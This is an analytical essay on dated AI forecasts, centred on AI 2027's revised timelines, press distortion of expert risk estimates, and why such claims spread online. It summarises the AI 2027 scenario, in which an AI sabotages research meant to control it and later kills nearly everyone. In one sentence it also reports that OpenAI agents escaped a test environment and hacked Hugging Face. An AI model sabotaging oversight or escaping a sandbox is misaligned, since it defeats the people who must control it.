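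People usually compare forecasters' records over many forecasts with a scoring rule. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple one in 1950. A forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

| Stated chance | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event happens |
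|---|---|---|
| 5% (the rival) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 25% (the forecaster) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 99% (the prophet) | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |

The rule gives people a reason to state the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 25% and says so can expect a score of about 0.19. Saying 5% to look sober would worsen the expected score to about 0.23, and saying 99% to frighten people would worsen it to about 0.74. A single score means little, because a prophet who claims certainty gets the best score whenever the prediction comes true, so the rule is only useful for an average over dozens of questions. It also needs a stated probability for each question, which scenarios seldom include.

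### What the authors of AI 2027 wrote

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, and much of it held up well. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more readable, listed the earlier post's mistakes in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Two of the predicted dates were too late. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not happened.

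*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are clever but unreliable. By early 2026 they help OpenBrain improve its AI software about one and a half times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027 they come close to automating programming, and China steals the company's best model. Each generation of AI then helps to build a better one, in what *AI 2027* calls an intelligence explosion, and by December 2027 the AI is superintelligent.

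During that year, staff notice signs that the AI has goals of its own and is sabotaging research meant to control it. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, and the story has a different ending for each outcome. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the AI is soon running factories, robots and much of the government. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and people survive. Lifland agreed with AXRP's interviewer that humanity is luckier in this ending than it should expect.

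AI 2027 has superintelligence arriving in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, human extinction in 2030. Its authors called it "one of many possible futures". Lifland says they wrote a second ending partly because they worried that readers of a single ending would think them more confident than they were. He puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone at under 50%, and recalls that many of the authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Extinction in 2030 requires every uncertain step to happen as it does in the story. For illustration, if the timing had a 20% chance, the race ending 60% and the killing 50%, the whole sequence would have a 6% chance.

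The 2027 date was already earlier than the authors' medians on the day of publication. In his launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that the other authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been "annoying". Lifland similarly told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things had about an 80% chance of going more slowly. 2027 can still be the most likely year under that description, as in the worked example above, where the event has an 80% chance of coming later.

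### Later dates, a grading, then earlier dates

The authors moved their predicted dates later during 2025. Critics, including one writing as titotal, found faults in the statistical model behind the scenario's timing, and the authors corrected some of them. In July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. In November, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and gave a new, very uncertain estimate of "around 2030". On 22 November the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction, explaining that they did not know when anyone would build AGI, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. They published a new model at the end of December.

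By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It also lists Kokotajlo's earlier medians as about 2070 in 2018 (the group's own reconstruction from a forecast he made on Metaculus), 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year, and 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025.

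In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on pace. They could not use a scoring rule like Brier's because they had attached no probability to each event. Their overall figure was about 65%, and they later added that by July it looked more like 75%.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a good deal. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs faults in real software, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. The scenario correctly predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants and that few people would use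 them.

The overall grade depends on choices the forecasters made themselves. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while the mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. On METR's measure of how long a programming task AI can handle, progress was at 104% of the pace in one version of the forecasters' model and 66% of the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. To their credit, they reported all of these figures and used the less flattering one as the headline.

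Good grades for 2025 are also weaker support for *AI 2027* than they seem. An accurate prediction sets a forecaster apart only from people who expected something else, and many people expected AI to improve steadily in 2025. Revenue is an exception, because forecasters in the survey Epoch AI reported on underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. The distinctive prediction of *AI 2027* is an intelligence explosion, which grades for 2025 can't test.

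The grading implies later dates for the scenario's intelligence explosion, in which AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence. The scenario places this in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the 65% range was too early, because they expected growth in computing power to slow down, and preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030.

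Then the dates moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives forecasts for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts changed partly because new data showed that the length of the tasks AI could handle was doubling about every four months, faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him. That judgement may have been sensible, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a doubling time.

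In August the group tried another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of twenty. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. His overall median was earlier, November 2027. The group also estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

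The ranges around these medians are very wide. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

The medians that the two forecasters gave since publication, for three different milestones, are:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
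| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row shows the biggest change because its milestone is harder. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now thought it would probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate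 all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The main reason was METR's estimates. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

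By the same arithmetic as for an empty date, this miss counted heavily against the group's model. Any rival model that had given the speed-up a 20% chance would have gained at least fivefold on it. The group admitted that its model had made the result unlikely, looked for the cause, and came to no firm conclusion. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and if the true figure were 1.3, AI's share of it would be only about 1.2. The shift to 2027 therefore depends heavily on one organisation's central estimate for one company, although several of the group's simpler extrapolations also gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

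Other people who follow these forecasts closely changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from 18 November, put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz also thought that much of the news was old, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and that anyone who needed METR to confirm it had updated too late.

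### How the press reported the delay

The AI Futures Project objected to stories that appeared in January 2026, after the new model came out with later dates. The project named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. The Mirror's headline was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), on the trade site eWeek, called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

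The article in Inc, a business magazine, differed most from AI 2027. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, states that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, nobody dies that month. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the killing comes in 2030, in only one of the two endings. Sheridan may have combined the month AI 2027 was published with the year in its title. The article does not mention the second ending or the probabilities, and adds that the authors "are going back on their predictions".

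The Guardian's article was more careful in the body than in the opening. The Irish Examiner's reprint, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, begins with an expert who has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", but later reports that 2027 was a "most likely" guess, that some of the team had expected a longer wait, and that extinction by mid-2030 was "one possible ending". The AI Futures Project accused the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror of implying that the team had been confident about 2027. The accusation is fair to Inc but a little harsh on the Guardian, which included the correct information further down. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* also gives 2027 as the most likely year, under a headline about a "doom timeline".

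The articles in the Guardian and the Independent nevertheless made the mistake described earlier of comparing a mode with something else. They set the old modal year, 2027, against the new model's estimates of the early 2030s for automated programming and 2034 for superintelligence. Reporters also took the 2034 figure for Kokotajlo's opinion, but it came from Lifland's settings, which the model's website displayed by default. The site labelled the settings as Lifland's, and the group has since made Kokotajlo's the default.

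Kokotajlo's median for AGI still moved back by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The Independent's "about a three-year delay" was therefore roughly right, although it came from the wrong comparison. The authors accept some of the blame, since they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

More errors appeared as one outlet rewrote another's story. The Guardian correctly reported that AI kills everyone in the scenario "by mid-2030". TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, changed this to "by the mid-2030s", which is several years later.

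### Whether a dated title invites that reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the title "AI 2027" was a mistake. In the discussion under his *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that using it meant sacrificing credibility, once 2027 came, for the sake of "pretending to be a prophet". He had long been telling people to stop trading timelines like star signs. Others in the discussion answered that his own remarks imply a date. In 2022 he had written that children conceived then had a "fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which seems to point to the late 2020s.

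Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. In the survey the team held to choose a title, Kokotajlo's favourites were "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027", followed by "What Superintelligence Looks Like". With hindsight, he thought that only the last would have been better than "AI 2027". Another participant doubted that the title mattered, arguing that nobody would hold the year against the team if AI was plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that otherwise a title with 2029 in it would not have spared them criticism. A third participant thought that no other title would have drawn as much attention.

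Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that JD Vance, the US vice president, read AI 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the response was far larger than the team's median expectation, and that the scenario's name was one of the reasons so many readers concentrated on the timing. Some fixed on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it was not the team's median forecast. Lifland still counts it as a gain that many readers came to think AI might advance quickly. The team had also hoped for serious alternative scenarios, and he was disappointed that few people wrote them.

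The title seems to have encouraged the misreading, and other wording contributed. AI 2027 introduces its scenario as a "best guess" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". A reader has to know what a modal year is to see how someone can make a best guess at 2027 and also think that the year will probably pass without the event. The November note explains this, but it came more than seven months after publication. The errors in Inc are different, because anyone who reads the scenario to the end can see that nobody dies in 2027.

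The group still puts years in its titles. Its next scenario, *AI 2040*, was published in July 2026. According to Axios, it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making the companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. The year is a goal, so a reader who takes it for a forecast will think the group is far less worried than it is. The update of 10 November has the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which makes a probable event sound certain and will be easy to quote against the group if 2027 is uneventful.

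### Whether revised dates are a prophet's excuse

Prophets often respond to a failed date by announcing a new one, and some religious groups have done so several times. Critics can say that Kokotajlo is doing the same, since his date went from 2027 to 2028 to 2030 and then back again, and that a forecaster who is always free to revise the date can never be wrong.

The April update answers in its subtitle, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median has moved both ways, earlier between 2018 and 2022, later between early 2025 and January 2026, and earlier again in the updates since then. Every revision came before 2027 began, so none was made to excuse a date that had passed without the predicted event. All of them came with reasons, several of which were measurements that other people could check.

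Revising in both directions does not show that a forecaster is doing well, however, because random revisions would also go both ways. A better test is whether each revision can be predicted from the one before. Kokotajlo's median moved later at every step from February 2025 to January 2026, and then the group's dates moved earlier three times in a row. Some drift towards later dates is normal while nothing has happened, as the worked example showed, but runs like these suggest that a forecaster is taking in the news a little at a time. This fits Mowshowitz's complaint that people were belatedly fixing their own failure to update. Updating too slowly is a forecasting fault, different from a prophet's.

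The AI 2027 group now has much more credibility to lose than it did in April 2025. Suppose "likely" means roughly 60%, and a sceptic gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 10% chance. If the year ends without one, the group's standing against the sceptic falls by more than half (0.40 divided by 0.90 is 0.44). If one arrives, it rises sixfold. The result will hardly separate the group from Mowshowitz, though. If his figure is 45%, the group's standing against him would fall by about a quarter without a Superhuman AI Researcher and rise by about a third with one.

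Two things could still prevent a clear verdict on the forecast. First, it holds only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the forecasters are themselves calling for one. If governments or companies did slow down and the milestone did not arrive, the forecast would be untested, and people would argue about whether the slowdown had been large enough to matter. Second, the milestone is hard to observe, because it is defined by which a company would keep if it had to choose between its researchers and its AI, and no company is likely to make that choice in public. Redwood Research raised a similar problem with Anthropic's prediction, saying that if companies keep their most powerful systems to themselves for a while, outsiders may not be able to tell on the predicted date whether the prediction has come true.

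## How dated claims spread online when AI models are released

Most people who see a dated prediction about AI see it secondhand. Journalists turned the most likely year in AI 2027 into a date for the end of the world, and the same thing can happen on X within hours. Confident claims seem to attract more attention than cautious ones, and people who repeat a claim leave out its qualifications. New AI systems and accidents revive old hopes and fears, and some people make money from the attention. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

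### Confident predictions get more attention

The most useful numbers come from research on climate predictions. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 dated predictions of climate catastrophe, 48 of which had expired by the end of 2020. Predictions that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence, measured by the number of web search results.

They also found that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than non-scientists do. They suggest that when the media prefer to quote non-scientists, the bias may be against uncertainty, not science. That is plausible, but fame could produce the same pattern. Many non-scientists who make striking predictions are well known, and websites repeat what well-known people say whether or not they hedge. If famous people rarely hedge, hedged predictions will have fewer search results even if editors don't object to hedging.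 The number of search results also reflects pages, not readers, and includes pages that ridicule a prediction as well as those that endorse it.

X shows how many views each post has had, which allows a rough comparison of how far posts about AI spread. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced in a thread of seven posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and added a probability. *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a round-up by the news site Zeteo of warnings from nine people in the field, reproduces the posts with their view counts two days later. The post in Coxon's thread that included a date had 24.1 million views. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million, although he had hedged it with "I personally think". A post by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote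 that he didn't know what probability he would give to extinction, had 506,000.

Coxon's opening post had far more views than any of these, over 150 million by the same day according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. In the post, Coxon accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" but gives no date. These figures can't isolate the effect of certainty, because the first post of a thread usually gets the most views and Hubinger's job title probably mattered more than his wording. They do show that a hedged estimate can reach a very large audience.

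Readers may also hear certainty that the writer did not express. Although Coxon had written "could", Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, thinks his "authoritative confidence" was one reason his warning spread. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion" after six weeks in the job.

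Forecasters state probabilities to admit uncertainty, but audiences may take them as measurements. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when most non-technical people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science, they assume it is an expert estimate of the kind an established field produces. No such field exists, since nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI.

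### From "could" to "by 2030"

In the third post of the thread, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and he gave the time as "by the end of the decade". He was reporting what other people believe, and he described the event as possible without giving a probability. He also didn't name a year, and the decade could end with 2029 or 2030 depending on how one counts.

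Several headlines changed Coxon's statement. In *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, on BroBible, Italiano (2026) replaced "could" with "can" and the end of the decade with 2030. Fortune's headline on Forlini's article kept "could" but also used 2030, and it presented the belief of "the people building AI" as Coxon's own claim. Zeteo's headline used "very soon". But Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, kept both "could" and "by the end of the decade" in a headline of ordinary length, so lack of space is a weak explanation for the changes.

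Hubinger's figure is easier to trace because people can miscopy either the probability or the time frame. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. The simplest change was to leave out the time frame. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits it from the headline, as does Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), though the BBC summary that Slashdot printed below the headline gives it correctly. In the same week, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction, which Zeteo also reports without a time frame.

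Others replaced the period with Coxon's. Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) combined another man's probability with Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon, who had given no probability. The blogger paddo (2026) wrote "over 10% this decade" in the summary of *I Agree With Jacob*. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under the headline. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) gave no number but similarly reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned of everyone's death before the end of the decade.

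If the risk is exactly 10% over ten years and the same in each year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is a little over 4%, so the wrong version, "10% by 2030", more than doubles it. Hubinger may well think the danger varies from year to year, in which case his figure for 2030 could be higher or lower, but he did not give one. In January 2031, if everyone is still alive, readers who remember the wrong version will judge him as if his prediction had expired, though it will have more than five years left to run.

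Accurate versions were at least as easy to find as inaccurate ones. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept "more than", "could" and "the next 10 years" in its headline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" but kept the ten years. Chen, paddo and The News International all gave the correct period further down the same page as the wrong one. The mistakes were mostly in headlines and summaries, which are the parts people share and often the only parts they read.

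The figure was also attributed to more people as it spread. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) says that inside the AI companies "some experts privately fear" a double-digit risk of extinction within a decade. Hubinger is one expert, and he had said it publicly. The magazine may have had others in mind, since several of his colleagues had supported Coxon, but not all of them had given a number.

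Changing what a dated claim predicts can distort it as much as changing its date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he expected the capabilities of its AI systems to be "quite scary" in the next six months to a year. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quotes him correctly, but under a headline that reads "something terrifying could happen in a matter of months". The headline is about an event rather than the capabilities Amodei predicted, so a reader who sees no terrifying event by the autumn of 2027 may conclude that he was wrong even if the systems turn out as he expected.

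### What a new model adds

People had hopes and fears about AI long before the models existed. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, describe an earlier study of thirty years of New York Times coverage, in which worry about losing control of AI grew alongside hope for its benefits in fields such as healthcare. Their own study uses software to sort millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 into topics. It also draws on 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They describe how people use frames, or ready-made ways of interpreting something new, to cope with the pace of the news. One of the main disputes they found is whether to slow or speed up AI development.

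This supports the idea that each new system prompts people to repeat positions they already hold. But Anthis and colleagues were building a theory, not testing whether dated predictions become more common after a release. Their data end in 2024, so they cover GPT-4 but none of the later releases discussed here. The evidence for those is mostly journalists' impressions and a few view counts.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, which gave a minimum length for the pause but did not predict when a disaster would happen. Hopes for GPT-4 were just as vague about time. Microsoft researchers who had tested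 it wrote that month that it showed "sparks" of AGI. Serazio (2026) opens *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* with an account of the 2023 alarm that readers would take for news from autumn 2026, then mentions that it happened three and a half years earlier.

In January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produced. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and promoted it as similar to having an expert with a doctorate on call. Many of the posts that followed were complaints, and a good number of those were about OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, an older model whose manner people liked, rather than these claims. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Critics took the launch as a sign that major change was further off than Altman had suggested. Press coverage suggested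 general disappointment, but nobody seems to have measured how many reactions were disappointed and how many were pleased.

In 2026 the fears had a nearer date, and they are hard to tie to one release. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April and GPT-6 Astra in the autumn, and both added to a general sense that AI was quickly becoming more powerful. Again, there seems to be no count of posts about either. Writers who tried to explain the reaction to Coxon mostly pointed to other causes. Forlini mentions the public's worries about jobs and data centres, and the discovery that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, adds a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck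 on damp ground, and says the ground had dried out by September.

Some comparisons with earlier resignations support this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four notable departures or group statements about AI safety between 2023 and Coxon's resignation. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", had about a million in two days. Coxon's had 169 million within five days, roughly 28 times as many as Leike's, though the content was similar and Coxon was less senior. This suggests that the audience or the circumstances had changed more than the message. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, attributes the difference to the audience, arguing that people were now scared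 enough to believe the warning.

paddo has a different explanation, which is that Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said. When earlier researchers resigned, their former employers mostly kept quiet. This time Hubinger agreed within about an hour and a half, two other Anthropic researchers supported the account, and Amodei told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. It is a good point, but the opening post must already have been spreading for Hubinger's reply to get so much attention. With only one case of this size, nobody can say how much the incidents, the confirmation and luck each contributed.

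Hopeful claims spread in the same weeks, and some were more confident than Coxon's. Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, that the death of humanity "is not coming" and that "the most magical age in human history" is. Messer does not hedge either claim or give a probability, and sets no date by which the magical age should have arrived.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that hopeful claims about AGI usually promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. He calls this "deep hype". Ordinary hype about a product creates a short burst of excitement, followed by disappointment when the product arrives, but deep hype is almost impossible to check, so excitement and investment can continue for years. The paper is a theoretical reading of statements by leading figures in the industry,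 and it doesn't measure whether vaguer promises last longer. It also treats AGI as having no established technical feasibility, a position that was easier to maintain in 2025 than it is now. Its argument still suggests a problem with counting expired predictions. Someone who warns of doom by a certain date risks embarrassment, while someone who promises abundance without a date does not, so the fearful side may collect more visible failures even if both sides are equally wrong.

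Some hopeful claims are less vague, such as Altman's forecast for 2025. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 are more precise than anything in Coxon's thread. The hopes in companies' advertisements are small and immediate. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, looked at more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of helping people to start businesses. Companies showed AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. These commercials show AI saving people some trouble now, but give no dates for curing disease or ending poverty.

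### Whether doom is marketing

Many sceptics think AI companies profit from predictions of doom. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes "the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", and Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story the AI industry itself has imposed. Coxon seems to have expected this suspicion, since he added that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

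Serazio gives the most careful version of the argument that warnings of doom work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. To justify that, they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end history sounds like exactly that. He writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely manage some work emails. He adds that a warning can work as an advertisement even if the risk is real and no one intends it that way.

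Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the 2023 open letter, which fits the idea that warnings of doom attract investment. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, claims that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time someone warns of extinction. But better models and growing revenue also raised investment, and neither Marcus nor Serazio compares investment after warnings with investment at other times. Investors might also pay less for a company if they thought its own staff wanted the government to stop it.

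Most of the facts about Coxon suggest that his warning was not a sales pitch. According to a press report that paddo cites, he left before his first Anthropic shares had vested, so he gave up money to issue it. He wrote that fixing the problem might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which would hurt the business of any company that sells new models. He also said that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private, which is the opposite of what they should do if they were using fear to sell their products.

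The companies' official reactions don't look like a publicity campaign either. Anthropic told CBS News that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news organisations. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. A company that wanted publicity would have had ways to get it with less political risk.

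What staff say about their own motives is weaker evidence, because a marketer would also deny marketing. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asks whether they will still feel this way when Anthropic's shares go on sale. However, Marcus accepts that at least some people at the companies really believe in the extinction scenario, though he thinks it absurd. He objects to the effect of the warnings, so the staff's sincerity does not answer his complaint. It does not answer Serazio's either, because he also allows that the person giving the warning may mean it.

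Marketing therefore explains little about why researchers make these claims. It might partly explain why the companies tolerate them, and paddo notes that Amodei agreed with Coxon's diagnosis while publishing a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. In its broadest form, the theory is also hard to disprove, because it can treat a company's warnings of danger as advertising for its power and its reassurances as advertising for its safety.

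Coxon's supporters planned part of the publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes. On the same day, the podcaster Joe Rogan released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and considers it normal for anyone who leaves a job with a message. He doubts that anybody involved, including Coxon, knew how far it would go. People who warn about extinction also have financial interests. Marcus estimates that they have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more.

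The media have a simpler motive, which Lambert sums up as "fear sells". Fortune alone published at least six articles about the affair or the wider argument between 10 September and 16 October, including Lichtenberg's explanation of why the thread had spread, Serazio's complaint that the predictions of doom were a sales pitch, and Messer's promise of a magical age. A publisher can profit from the dispute without preferring doom to salvation. Some responses were less dramatic. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) reports that security experts thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

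Individual writers and video makers are in the same position. X and TikTok pay some of their users according to the attention their posts attract, and newsletter writers depend on subscriptions. Osterhout's article, whose title refers to the men who will destroy humanity, was for paying subscribers. Tenbarge, who argues against panic, also asks readers to subscribe. The money gives people a reason to exaggerate in either direction, but it is impossible to say how much exaggeration it causes without figures comparing what posts about AI doom earn with what other posts earn.

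### The Rapture of September 2025

A year before Coxon's thread, a prediction unrelated to AI spread in much the same way, although no company or new product was involved. Joshua Mhlakela, a South African, said that Jesus had appeared to him in a dream in 2018 and promised to come for his church on 23 and 24 September 2025. Some Christians expect Christ to take believers up to heaven in this event, known as the Rapture. Mhlakela also said that the chaos afterwards would prevent the 2026 football World Cup. The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025) describes the resulting anxiety on TikTok under the tag #rapturetok, and the disappointment and anger of some users when the dates passed. Some had supposedly sold their homes and cars.

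Much of the trend consisted of jokes. People who did not believe the prediction posted mock advice on what to wear and what to do with the pets. These jokes had to include the prediction to be funny, and TikTok recommends videos largely by how people respond to them, whatever their reasons. So people who were laughing at Mhlakela also helped spread his date to new people. How much they added to its reach is unknown, because counts of videos or views do not separate belief from ridicule.

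Rebuttals also helped spread Coxon's claim. The full title of Marcus's reply to Anderson Cooper, the CNN presenter who interviewed him, denies that AI will kill all humans "by 2030". Anyone who shares it to calm people down passes on a definite prediction, with a year that Coxon had not used in the sentence about the end of the decade. Marcus has good reason to answer the fear and can hardly do so without describing it, but he could have kept the word "could", which made the original claim less definite.

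The Rapture prediction changed less as it spread than the predictions about AI did, probably because it was simpler. Mhlakela named two days and gave no probability, so even a joke could repeat the whole claim accurately. The predictions about AI came with conditions and estimates that take a sentence or two to explain, so people who passed them on had more chances to get them wrong. Mhlakela's dates also passed within days of becoming famous, whereas people can repeat "10% by 2030" for four more years before anything happens to contradict it.

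## How many people expect a near end or rescue, and how they act on it

View counts don't show how many people believed Mhlakela or Coxon. People can also say the end is near without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. Someone can tell a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity and keep paying into a pension. To find out whether people mean what they say in surveys, researchers need to observe choices that require giving something up, and good tests of this kind are rare.

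### The third who expect to see the end

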